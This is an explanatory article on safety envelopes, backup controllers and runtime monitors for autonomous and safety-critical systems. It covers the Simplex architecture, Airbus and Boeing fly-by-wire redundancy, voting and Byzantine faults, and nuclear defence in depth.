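# Safety envelopes, backup layers and monitors for autonomous systems

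## What are safety envelopes, backup layers and monitors?

Safety envelopes, backup layers and monitors help keep a machine safe when nobody can fully verify its controller, which may be a pilot, a complicated program or a model trained on data. Engineers surround the controller with simpler parts that they can check more thoroughly. Some enforce fixed limits, and others can take control when needed. Aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works have relied on them for decades, and developers of robots and self-driving cars now apply them to machine-learned software.

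### A car approaching a wall

A car is driving straight towards a wall, and a planning program chooses its speed. The planner weighs comfort, journey time and traffic, and it may be too complex for anyone to verify. A much smaller program runs alongside it and checks a single rule many times a second: the distance to the wall must exceed the car's stopping distance plus a margin. While there is room, the planner's commands reach the wheels unchanged. When the distance has shrunk almost to the limit, the small program disconnects the planner and hands control to a brake controller, which can only brake hard and hold the car still.

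The planner is the primary controller, the capable but not fully verified component that normally decides what the system does. The brake controller is the backup controller, which is simpler and better verified. The program that compares the distances is the monitor, which checks the system's state or another component's output and can trigger an intervention. The combinations of speed and distance that satisfy the rule make up the safety envelope, the set of states or actions within which the system may operate. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such designs, points out that the primary controller can also be a human. Its leading example is a system on F-16 fighters that takes over when the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

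The envelope has to be tighter than "do not touch the wall". Hobbs and colleagues imagine the car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, when it has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. A monitor that enforced only the rule against touching the wall would act too late, so the envelope must exclude every state from which a collision is unavoidable. The remaining states form the safe set. From each of them, some available action can still keep the car within its limits for all later time.

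The monitor and the brake controller do not depend on how the planner makes its decisions, so a team can install a new planner without verifying the other two parts again. But dividing the work this way also has drawbacks. Hobbs and colleagues list added cost and complexity, more components that can fail and more openings for an attacker. They advise against the arrangement where a simple controller could do the whole job, and they do not regard it as a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller.

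Two components in the car can now apply the brakes. Having more than one component able to do the same job is called redundancy. Only braking is redundant here, because the backup cannot drive the car to its destination. Diversity means building redundant components differently so that they are less likely to share a fault. A radar and a camera that both measure the distance to the wall are diverse. Two identical cameras are redundant but not diverse, so the same fog will blind both. Diversity is easier to claim than to show, and Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in the expert seminar report *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, warn against claiming it without proof that the components are sufficiently dissimilar.

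Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can reach a harmless state after a failure. A car can usually do this by stopping, which makes the brake controller a good last resort. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so it has to be fail-operational, which means it can keep working after a failure. Its backup controller might steer it into a circle that is known to be clear. In aviation documents, "fail-safe" has a broader meaning. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses the term for a design approach that assumes any single part may fail and requires that no such failure be catastrophic. Under that definition, a second engine that keeps the aircraft flying is a fail-safe measure.

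### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, and the distinction shows where a protective layer can act. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

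Suppose a programmer enters the wrong braking strength into the monitor. The wrong number is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years if the car is only driven slowly. One day the car approaches a wall at speed, and the monitor computes a stopping distance of 30 metres when the true figure is 45. The incorrect distance is an error. If the monitor therefore brakes too late and the car hits the wall, the crash is a failure. But a second sensor or an alert driver might stop the car first, in which case the error doesn't cause a failure. Most designs in this field assume that faults will exist and try to prevent them from leading to failures.

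Avižienis and colleagues note that a system can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

### What "deterministic" promises

A deterministic bound is a limit enforced by a fixed rule that gives the same result for the same input, whatever the primary controller outputs. If the rule keeps a memory, such as a count of recent warnings, that memory is part of the input. In the car, 30 metres of clear road and a stopping distance of 35 metres always produce a braking command, whichever version of the planner is running. Engineers can test such a rule case by case and replay its results after an accident.

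The verdict can still be wrong. A stopping distance calculated for dry asphalt is too short on ice, so the monitor will always react too late there. A rule about the wall ahead doesn't cover a cyclist coming from the side. If the sensor reports 80 metres when the wall is 40 metres away, the rule will allow the approach every time. The distance may even come from a neural network that processes camera images, in which case the comparison is deterministic but the car as a whole is still subject to the network's mistakes.

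Mathematical proof does not remove the difficulty, because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, a safety guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from that model. Participants in a seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues reached a similar view of formal methods, the techniques for proving properties of a design. They concluded that the proofs depend on context and are not absolute. Repeatability can even work against safety when engineers add a second copy of the same rule, because both copies will make the same mistake at the same moment. This is a simple case of common-cause failure, in which several layers fail from one shared cause.

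### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Whether testing alone can make a planner trustworthy depends on how safe it has to be. The best-known target comes from commercial aviation. US rules for large aircraft require that a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The FAA interprets this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

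The one-in-a-billion target dates from the 1960s, when the British authorities certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems. That left one in ten million for all system-related catastrophes together. Since analysing all the hazards at once was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one in a billion. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA states that it is not a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the target is also not enough by itself, because generally no single failure is allowed to lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is calculated to be.

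Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software can have a failure rate, even though a program does not wear out and a deterministic one always treats a given input the same way. Inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the program encounters the ones it mishandles as if by chance, and a rate can describe how often this happens.

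That rate is hard to measure. If *n* copies of a system run at once and the mean time to failure is *μ*, the expected wait for the first failure is *μ*/*n*. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Ten copies would take about 114,000 years on average to produce the first failure, and ten thousand copies would take 114 years. At the aviation figure of one in a billion per hour, which is ten times less strict, ten thousand copies would still need more than eleven years on average to produce a single failure, which is very weak evidence for a rate.

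Extrapolating from how a program improves as programmers remove bugs does not avoid the long wait. Butler and Finelli fitted curves to this improvement in six experimental programs and extended them to the required reliability. For one program, assuming ten inputs a second, the curve reached that reliability after the removal of 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of running time. Across the six programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the curves hold so far beyond the data.

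The same calculation gives a manageable 16 months for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second, but a flight-control computer handles ten inputs a second or more. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case and valuable where it can be done, but concedes that it is unlikely to be practical in every case. This view is closer to Littlewood's in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* than the titles suggest. Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". Testing can support modest claims, but it falls several orders of magnitude short of supporting a claim of one in a billion.

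Learned software makes the problem worse. Engineers have well-founded theories of how conventional hardware and software fail, and they use these to decide what to test. Troubitsyna and colleagues reported in 2024 that no comparable theory existed for learned models. Some developers of self-driving cars instead accumulate miles without a crash, first with a safety driver and then without one. The seminar's participants objected that the software may change during the count, so that the miles no longer all come from one system. They also objected that a single crash upsets the statistics, and that the manufacturer may then argue that the crash was a freak event or that the problem is already fixed in the next version.

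According to the FAA, exhaustive testing may still suit simple systems with few functions, but for complex ones it can be impossible because nobody can list all the states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. A one-line rule and a brake controller are simple enough to test this way. Adding a small program beside the planner therefore moves the heaviest burden of proof from the planner, which nobody can test sufficiently, to components small enough to examine almost completely.

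### Names and origins

The arrangement has many names, partly because, as Hobbs and colleagues observe, people in different fields have repeatedly reinvented it. The broadest term is runtime assurance, so called because the system checks its primary controller, and overrides it where needed, during operation, whereas traditional verification finishes before operation starts. "Safety filter" refers to the system's place in the signal path, where it takes in a proposed command and puts out a permitted one that stays as close to the proposal as safety allows. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, call it a shield, often meaning one that blocks dangerous actions while the software is still learning.

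The term "safety cage" emphasises the boundary and refers to a rule-based supervisor that replaces a controller's output when that output would leave the safety envelope. In a "doer/checker" design, a complex doer proposes actions and a simpler checker can veto them. A veto may not be enough, since a moving car with no valid command still needs something to stop it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for arguing that systems with learned components are safe, use the term "guard" and divide their monitor into environmental, health and behaviour guards.

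Controllers with similar names can behave differently after they intervene. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which take over permanently and finish the job with a simpler method, perhaps less well. A vehicle described only as having "a backup" could have either type.

The oldest source of these methods is replicated calculation. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell's *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* traces it to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner held that the surest check on a calculation was to give it to "separate and independent computers" (then people), and that the check was stronger still if they used different methods. The electronic computers of the late 1940s had unreliable parts, so their builders duplicated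 units and compared the results, or triplicated them and took a vote. Later researchers extended the idea to software, for instance by having separate teams write the same program. Industry separately developed protection systems, which are separate from the normal controls and shut a process down when a temperature or pressure passes a set limit. The general standard IEC 61508 now covers electrical and programmable equipment of this kind. Supervised software controllers came from control engineering, computer science and aerospace. Their best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches from the primary controller to a backup.

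## How do aircraft and other critical systems arrange their backups?

The car in front of the wall needed only one backup, because braking to a halt ended the danger. An airliner must keep flying after a failure, perhaps for hours, and then land, so its designers give it several backups and accept that the later ones will control the aircraft less well. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, is a well-documented example. Its pilots fly with small sidesticks that have no mechanical link to the wings or tail. Computers read the sticks, calculate how far each control surface should move and send electrical signals to hydraulic actuators, an arrangement called fly-by-wire.

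### The A320's paired computers

Seven computers control the aircraft's flight surfaces. Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) normally control pitch and roll. Three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) move the spoilers, which are panels on top of the wing. Two of the three SECs can also take over the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. Two flight augmentation computers handle the rudder.

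Each ELAC and SEC contains two separate computers. The command half calculates an order and drives the actuator. The monitoring half does its own calculation, compares the result with the command half's and checks the surface's position. The command half might, for example, order ten degrees of elevator when the monitoring half calculates four. If the gap stays above a set threshold for a set time, relays disconnect the whole unit from the actuators. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, explain that the threshold and the time limit are both compromises. Settings that are too tight will disconnect healthy units over small sensor errors or timing differences, while looser ones let larger errors through, so the designers have to assess how the aircraft copes with any error too small or too brief to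 trigger the cut-off.

When the two halves of a computer disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which half has failed, so the whole computer has to give up control. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, treat the pair as a fail-safe building block because after a fault it stops sending orders instead of sending a wrong one. With only one pair, that loss of control would be fatal, so the designers make the aircraft fail-operational by installing several pairs and fixing the order in which they take over.

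ELAC2 normally controls pitch. According to the Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau (ESIB), control passes to ELAC1 if ELAC2 fails, then generally to SEC2 and finally to SEC1. The backup computers are already running, so the change is almost instant and the control surfaces jerk only slightly. An ELAC may control pitch only if it can move the left elevator, the right elevator and the stabiliser, the larger tail surface that the elevators hinge on, while a SEC needs to be able to move only one of them. A single working computer is enough to fly the aircraft safely. The later A340-600 has four computers for pitch, though Traverse and colleagues say that three would meet the safety objectives. The fourth allows the aircraft to take off with one broken.

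Four copies of one design could all fail together, so Airbus used different designs. Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around a Motorola 68010 processor, and SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around an Intel 80186. The command and monitoring halves of each computer also run different software, so there are four programs in all. A bug shared by both halves could drive a surface the wrong way undetected, because the halves would not disagree. A bug shared by the ELACs and SECs could shut all of them down. Briere and colleagues call this diversity an additional precaution that does not lower the quality required of each program. The computers are also in three different places, and their wires take separate routes through the aircraft.

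The SECs have fewer functions than the ELACs, and Traverse and colleagues consider them more robust for that reason, as with the simple brake controller beside the car's planner. They describe two flights on which the SECs helped. On an A320, both ELACs stopped working when the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose, because one batch contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340, a peculiar hardware failure temporarily disabled all three main computers. Two incidents selected by the manufacturer are not enough to estimate a failure rate, but both were common-cause failures that identical spares would not have survived.

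Diversity takes effort to maintain. As the number of chip suppliers falls, two teams that choose parts independently become more likely to choose the same ones, so Airbus now has its teams agree on different parts. Accidental differences can be harmful. Since 2009, engineers have been able to load new software into some A320 flight computers without replacing the hardware. Airbus' *A320 Family Aircraft configuration* warns that a mixture of incompatible versions could send conflicting orders to the two actuators on one elevator, making them push against each other.

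### From normal law to mechanical backup

Airbus calls the rule that turns stick movements into control surface movements a "control law". In normal law, pulling the stick requests a load factor, which is the ratio of lift to weight and equals 1 g in level flight. The computer moves the elevators to produce that load factor, but keeps it between +2.5 g and −1 g with the flaps retracted, and between +2 g and 0 g with the flaps extended. It also keeps the nose between 30 degrees above the horizon and 15 degrees below it.

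If the pilot holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft banks to 67 degrees and no further, according to the aviation safety reference SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, although Briere and colleagues give 65. This limit is closely related to the limit on load factor, because in a level turn at bank angle *φ* the wings must carry 1/cos *φ* times the aircraft's weight, a load factor that reaches 2.5 g at about 66 degrees. If the pilot lets go of the stick at any bank above 33 degrees, the aircraft rolls back to 33.

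The limit on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, prevents a stall, in which the airflow separates from the wing and lift collapses. Normal law has two thresholds below the stall angle. Above the first, α-prot, the stick commands the angle of attack directly instead of a load factor. Pulling the stick all the way back gives the second, α-max, and releasing it returns the aircraft to α-prot. The values vary with the flap setting, among other things. On one A320 flying slowly with its flaps out, α-prot was 14.5 degrees. The aircraft can also apply full thrust automatically if the angle becomes too high.

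When failures accumulate, the aircraft drops to simpler laws and loses these limits in stages.

| Level | How the pilot controls pitch | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal law | Stick requests a load factor | Load factor, pitch, bank, angle of attack, high speed |
| Alternate law | Stick requests a load factor | Load factor. The pitch and bank limits are gone. A gentle nose-down push and a stall warning replace the angle-of-attack limit. High-speed protection is weaker or absent |
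| Direct law | Stick moves the elevators in proportion, and the pilot trims by hand | None |
| Mechanical backup | Trim wheel moves the stabiliser by cable | None |

The A330 has a milder version of alternate law that keeps the bank limit. On both aircraft, the limits disappear when the pilots already have other failures to deal with, because a limit is only as reliable as the measurements it uses. A false angle-of-attack reading could make an aircraft push its nose down to escape a stall that is not happening. Traverse and colleagues explain that the control law depends on how many of the three units that measure air data and motion are working. The aircraft enforces its limits when all three work. When only one works, the computers can check it only partially against other instruments, and warnings replace the limits. When none work, the aircraft switches to direct law.

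Airbus (2023) states that the protections of normal law remain after any single system failure but may be lost after some combinations of failures. This seems to conflict with SKYbrary's list for the A330, where one elevator fault is enough to trigger alternate law, unless "system" means something larger than a component.

Mechanical backup is meant to hold the aircraft level while the crew restarts the computers. The pilots have little besides the trim wheel for pitch and the pedals for the rudder. Pitch alone can also drop to mechanical backup. ESIB found that when this happened on an A320 training flight in Estonia in 2018, the crew controlled pitch with the trim wheel and engine thrust but could still roll the aircraft with the sidestick. Later models have moved away from cables. Yeh (2016), in *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers A320*, shows that the A350's last resort is a separate electrical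 system. It has its own control unit and its own generator, driven by one of the hydraulic circuits, so it can work after every main flight computer has failed.

### The Boeing 777's nine lanes

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three "lanes" that perform the same calculations. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, calls the lanes identical, but FlightGlobal reports that the three lanes in each computer have different microprocessors and separate power supplies. The two descriptions are consistent if "identical" refers only to the calculations.

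Each of the 777's three flight computers has three lanes. One lane sends out the results, and the other two can disconnect it if its output is wrong. The three computers then compare their commands for each actuator, and each passes on the middle value. All three calculate every command at once, whereas on the A320 one computer controls a given surface while the others wait. The 777 therefore loses some redundancy but no function when a lane fails. According to FlightGlobal, airlines can operate it indefinitely with one of the nine lanes out. Bartley adds that they can operate it for ten days with two lanes out in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer out.

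The 777 also drops to simpler modes as failures accumulate. It enters secondary mode after losing all its air data, for example. In this mode, the computers use simpler calculations and no longer provide envelope protection. In direct mode, four mainly analogue units pass the pilots' control inputs straight to the actuators. The pilots can also select direct mode with a switch, which lets them disconnect computers they no longer trust. If all electrical power fails, cables still connect the cockpit to the stabiliser and two of the spoiler panels.

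### Hard and soft limits

The larger difference between the A320 and the 777 is how they enforce the limits of the envelope. In normal law, the A320 has hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed however far the stick moves. The 777 has soft limits that the pilot can override. When a pilot banks too steeply, a motor turns the control wheel back with increasing force, but a pilot who pushes harder still gets the extra bank. The aviation magazine Airways sums up Boeing's approach as "command, don't constrain".

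Supporters of hard limits argue that these limits let a pilot react without hesitation. A pilot who has to dodge another aircraft can pull the stick fully back and leave the computer to find the tightest safe manoeuvre. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling while also avoiding the collision, and a frightened or disoriented pilot may push through the extra force on the stick. Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Regulations also require the structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, so a pilot about to hit a mountain might reasonably exceed the limit and accept some structural damage.

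An A320's ditching in the Hudson River in 2009, after birds had disabled both engines, provides evidence both for and against automatic stall protection. Investigators credited the captain with starting the auxiliary power unit, which kept the aircraft in normal law and preserved its stall protection (FAA, 2025). But according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the same protection inhibited the flare, the raising of the nose just before touchdown. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) notes that under certain conditions other features of the system weaken the pilot's inputs, so the aircraft does not reach α-max even with the stick fully back.

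How much this mattered is less certain. The angle of attack was about 13 degrees at touchdown, and a poster on a pilots' forum cited the accident report for an α-max 3.5 degrees higher. In reply, cwatters (2011) said that flying closer to the stall doesn't always slow the descent. A forum exchange is weak evidence, but the objection is sound for aircraft in general.

Some limits may be better hard and others soft. Exceeding the stall angle gains nothing, because lift falls, so a hard limit there has little downside as long as the sensors are right. Exceeding 2.5 g or 67 degrees of bank might occasionally save an aircraft, so the case for a soft limit is stronger there. Wrong sensor data is a problem for any hard limit. Airbus deals with it by switching to a lower control law when the sensors disagree, which only works if the computers detect the disagreement.

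### Voting among three

A computer can't determine which of two disagreeing instruments is right, but adding a third allows two to outvote one. In triple modular redundancy, three channels perform the same task and a voter selects one output. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips a single bit in one channel. The other two still produce the correct result and outvote it.

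No two sensors give exactly the same reading, so the 777 uses the middle of three values rather than requiring them to match. Suppose the aircraft is 200 feet above the ground and its radio altimeters read 198, 201 and 500 feet. The average would be wrong by about 100 feet. The middle value is 201, and it would still be 201 if the faulty altimeter read 5,000. A single bad reading can't move the result outside the range of the two good ones. But after one altimeter fails, there is no spare left. According to Bartley, if the remaining two then differ by more than a preset amount, the flight computers discard both, and the functions that need altitude have to operate without it.

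Voting works only if most of the voters are right. That condition failed on an A320 in 2008, when water froze in two of its angle-of-attack sensors, as AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reported. Voting also can't protect a value that is never voted on, which is what Daniels suspects happened when an A320 had an in-flight upset in October 2025. Daniels' software for the Airbus A380's landing gear kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, even though several redundant computers already ran the software.

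### Byzantine faults

In a Byzantine fault, different receivers get different values from the same component, unlike the altimeter that read 500 feet, which sent the same wrong number to all of them. A damaged connection can cause a Byzantine fault by producing a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which one computer reads as 0 and another as 1.

A faulty transmitter can defeat a vote by delivering different values to different computers. For example, three computers, A, B and C, each have their own altimeter. They exchange readings, and each uses the middle value. A reads 99 feet and B reads 101, which is normal variation, but C's transmitter is faulty, and its reading arrives at A as 90 and at B as 110. A takes the middle of 90, 99 and 101, which is 99. B takes the middle of 99, 101 and 110, which is 101. If the aircraft changes to its landing mode at 100 feet, A will change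 and B won't, even though both are working properly and have applied the same rule correctly.

A and B cannot identify the faulty computer by comparing what they received from C. When B passes on 110, A cannot tell whether C sent two different numbers or B garbled one. Leslie Lamport and two colleagues proved that, with ordinary messages, it takes four participants to tolerate one such fault, and in general 3*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* of them. With a fourth computer, D, the three healthy ones can pass on what they received from C, so all three hold the same set of numbers and reach the same result. Messages with signatures that no relay can forge reduce the number of participants needed.

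Byzantine faults have occurred on real aircraft. RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, summarises a 2003 paper by Driscoll, Hall, Sivencrona and Zumsteg on a series of incidents that almost grounded a major type of fly-by-wire airliner. Daniels, in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, describes an Airbus whose main flight computers shut down because their command and monitoring halves were not synchronised closely enough. The halves read different values for the same input and disagreed, although neither had broken. A reply in the same discussion identifies the type as the A330 and mentions an earlier case that the investigators had not recognised as Byzantine. The writer of the reply, who helped design the 777's cockpit information system, says it has full protection against such faults.

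### Nuclear plants and chemical works

Most of the A320's backups do the same job as the computer they replace. Nuclear engineers instead give each layer a different job, which begins when the previous layer has failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency distinguishes five levels of this "defence in depth".

| Level | Purpose | Example for a leak of cooling water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Good pipes and regular inspection |
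| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Normal pumps replace the lost water |
| 3 | Control accidents that the design anticipated | Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident | Measures to keep the containment building intact |
| 5 | Reduce harm from released radiation | Sheltering or evacuating people nearby |

The levels are meant to protect the separate physical barriers around the radioactive material, or to limit the harm if those barriers fail. The barriers are typically the fuel pellet, its metal cladding, the walls of the cooling circuit and the containment building.

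Shutting down a nuclear reactor is partly fail-safe. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction. But the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. For a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is around 200 megawatts. The cooling therefore has to be fail-operational, like the controls of an aircraft.

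Reactor protection systems often have four channels and shut the reactor down if any two send a shutdown signal. One channel can then be out for maintenance and another can fail without disabling the system, and a false reading in a single channel does not shut the reactor down.

The process industry, which includes chemical works and refineries, requires an independent protection layer to be able to prevent an accident by itself, whatever started it and whether or not the other layers have worked. For example, a tank of flammable liquid may have a controller that reads the level and closes the inlet valve when the tank is full, an alarm that warns an operator if the level rises too high, and an automatic trip that stops the flow if it rises further. If all three use the same level sensor and it sticks at half full, the controller keeps filling the tank and neither the alarm nor the trip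 activates, so the plant has no protection against that accident. To count as independent, the trip needs its own sensor, logic and valve.

By this standard, whether the A320's envelope protection counts as a separate layer depends on what goes wrong. If the pilot pulls too hard, the protection is independent of the cause and can prevent the stall alone. But it is part of the same control laws that fly the aircraft and relies on the same sensors, so false sensor readings can disable it or make it counteract the pilot's inputs.

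## How can a simple monitor contain a complex controller?

The Simplex architecture separates controlling the machine from keeping it within its limits, two jobs that the A320's control laws combine. Its decision module switches control to a much simpler backup when the primary controller's next command would be too dangerous. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued for this design in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

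### Why the backup should be simple

Sha's argument starts from three observations about software. Complex programs are harder to make reliable, the last few bugs take far more effort to find than the first, and every project has a finite budget. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a university lecture based on Sha's slides, turns them into a formula for the probability *R* that a program runs for a time *t* without failing:

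*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

Here *C* is the program's complexity, *E* is the effort that went into developing it and *k* is a constant.

Suppose one team with the whole budget writes a program that has a 90 per cent chance of completing a mission. If three teams share the budget, each program gets a third of the effort and its reliability falls to 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. A majority vote among the three succeeds about 82 per cent of the time, which is worse than the single program. In a presentation of Sha's paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo concludes that the single version does better nearly all the time.

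That conclusion depends on how reliable the single program is. Above about 96 per cent, the formula favours the vote, and safety-critical software ought to be well above that level. A better objection to voting, which Foo also reports, is that the calculation assumes the three programs fail independently, and nobody has a method for ensuring that they do.

Sha's alternative is to make one of the programs much simpler. If the backup is one tenth as complex as the primary and each receives half the budget, the formula gives the primary a reliability of 81 per cent and the backup about 98 per cent. If their failures were independent and a perfect test chose between them, the pair would succeed 99.6 per cent of the time. These figures illustrate the argument but do not prove it, because the formula is a convenient curve that fits the three observations.

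The lecture gives the example of a student who has to write a program that sorts a list. The student knows a slow method, bubble sort, and has a 50 per cent chance of getting a faster one, quicksort, right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. In Foo's solution, the program runs quicksort and then passes the result to bubble sort, which finishes quickly if the list is already in order. The student should now get at least a B. However, the simple part protects only the requirement it covers, which here is order, so if a faulty quicksort loses an item, bubble sort will sort the remaining items and the output will still be wrong.

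A car cannot undo a collision the way a program can sort a list again, so the decision module in a moving machine has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover.

### One control cycle

The backup can keep the system within its limits only from certain states. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, calls these states the recoverable region. This region can be smaller than the safe set because it depends on what the backup can do. A car that still has room to swerve around a wall is in the safe set, but if its backup can only brake, the car may already be outside the recoverable region.

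A Simplex system repeats the following steps, often many times a second:

1. Sensors take measurements, and software uses them to estimate the system's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The primary and the backup each calculate a command from this estimate.
3. The decision module predicts the state one cycle later if the primary's command goes through.
4. If the predicted state is in the recoverable region, the decision module sends the primary's command to the actuators. Otherwise it sends the backup's command.

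In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw adds that the software records the chosen command because it uses that command to make the next estimate.

The prediction in step 3 tests whether the backup could still recover if the switch came one cycle later. Suppose the car from the first section decides every tenth of a second and can brake at 8 m/s², so its stopping distance at speed *v* is *v*²/16. It is 30 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². One cycle later the car would be 27.99 metres from the wall and would need 25.50 metres to stop, so the decision module accepts the command.

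In the next cycle the planner commands the same acceleration. This time the car would end up 25.96 metres from the wall and need 26.01 metres to stop. The decision module rejects the command, the backup applies the brakes, and the car stops about 2.5 metres short of the wall. A monitor that checked only the present state would have accepted the command, because the car still had 27.99 metres of road and needed only 25.50 to stop. A tenth of a second later, the car would have been five centimetres too close to the wall to stop, even with full braking.

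### The guarantee and its premises

The safety proof works by induction, one cycle at a time. It assumes that the car starts in the recoverable region. In each cycle, either the primary's command keeps the car in the region, or the backup takes over and, by the definition of the region, keeps it there. The car therefore stays in the region for as long as it runs. The proof doesn't depend on how the primary calculates its commands, so it holds even for a planner that always outputs the worst possible command.

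To contain a complex controller, a simple monitor needs a correct model of the system and a correct estimate of its state, and it must switch in time to a working backup. The car example shows what happens when each of these is missing.

If the road is icy and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the decision module will switch at the same point as before, and the car will hit the wall at nearly 14 m/s (about 49 km/h). Engineers can allow for this by including uncertainty in the model, and Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that remain safe for every disturbance within a stated range. Engineers could design for the worst friction the car might meet, but the decision module would then take control from the planner much earlier on dry roads. The proof would still fail on a road more slippery than they had assumed.

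If the sensor reading is three metres too long, the car will brake with less than 25 metres left and hit the wall at almost 3 m/s. Crenshaw notes that an early Simplex system for balancing a pendulum could not have kept it upright with a faulty sensor. Designers can add a buffer for errors of known size. In one of Crenshaw's examples, a model car's position estimate must be accurate to within 0.25 metres, and the backup must keep the car 0.5 metres from a wall. The primary may operate only while the estimated distance is at least 0.75 metres, so the car is still at least 0.5 metres from the wall if the estimate is off by 0.25 metres.

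A system can also estimate how reliable its own measurements are. In a laboratory at the University of Illinois, model cars sometimes collided because a camera system misidentified them or got their positions wrong. Crenshaw redesigned the system so that it reported its confidence in each position, and the cars now stop when that confidence is too low.

A late switch is dangerous because the car keeps accelerating in the meantime. It hits the wall at 0.9 m/s if the switch comes one cycle late, and at 6.5 m/s if it comes two cycles late. The decision module must therefore not be held up if the primary controller's software crashes or enters an infinite loop. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) suggests setting a time limit, after which the decision module assumes a default command, and running the unverified controllers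 on separate hardware.

A backup can fail because it has a fault, such as worn brakes, or because it takes over too late to prevent harm with the limited actions it has. Phan and colleagues use the example of an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its backup can turn off the pump but cannot remove insulin that the primary controller has already delivered. The decision module therefore has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it, when the patient's blood sugar may still look normal.

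### Switching or correcting

Simplex is one kind of safety filter. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, a filter takes the current state *x* and the primary's desired command *u*des, and outputs a safe command *u*act that is as close as possible to *u*des. Designers often measure closeness by the size of the difference between the two commands, which turns the filter's task into an optimisation problem:

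minimise ‖*u* − *u*des‖² over all available commands *u* that keep the system safe

A Simplex filter can only use the primary's command or the backup's, so its interventions are abrupt. When the car was 27.99 metres from the wall, the planner commanded an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the backup replaced it with full braking. Reducing the acceleration to about 1.8 m/s² would have been the smallest correction that passed the same test. But this would have brought the car to the edge of the recoverable region, and the car would have had to brake fully a tenth of a second later.

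Designers can make the intervention gradual by limiting how fast the safety margin shrinks, with a stricter limit as the margin gets smaller. Suppose the car's margin is its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance, and the filter lets a margin of x metres shrink at no more than x metres per second. At 20 m/s, the car may hold its speed while the margin is at least 20 metres. With 10 metres left, it must brake at 4 m/s², and with none left, at its maximum of 8 m/s². Allowing the margin to shrink faster gives the planner more freedom but makes the braking later and harder.

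Hobbs and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation much like the example of the car and the wall. The monitors that corrected the command intervened more smoothly, but they were slightly more cautious because they limited how fast the margin could shrink. They also have to calculate how the margin responds to each command and solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, which takes more computing power and gives engineers more to verify. Some versions need no backup controller in theory, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend having one in case the optimiser finds no solution.

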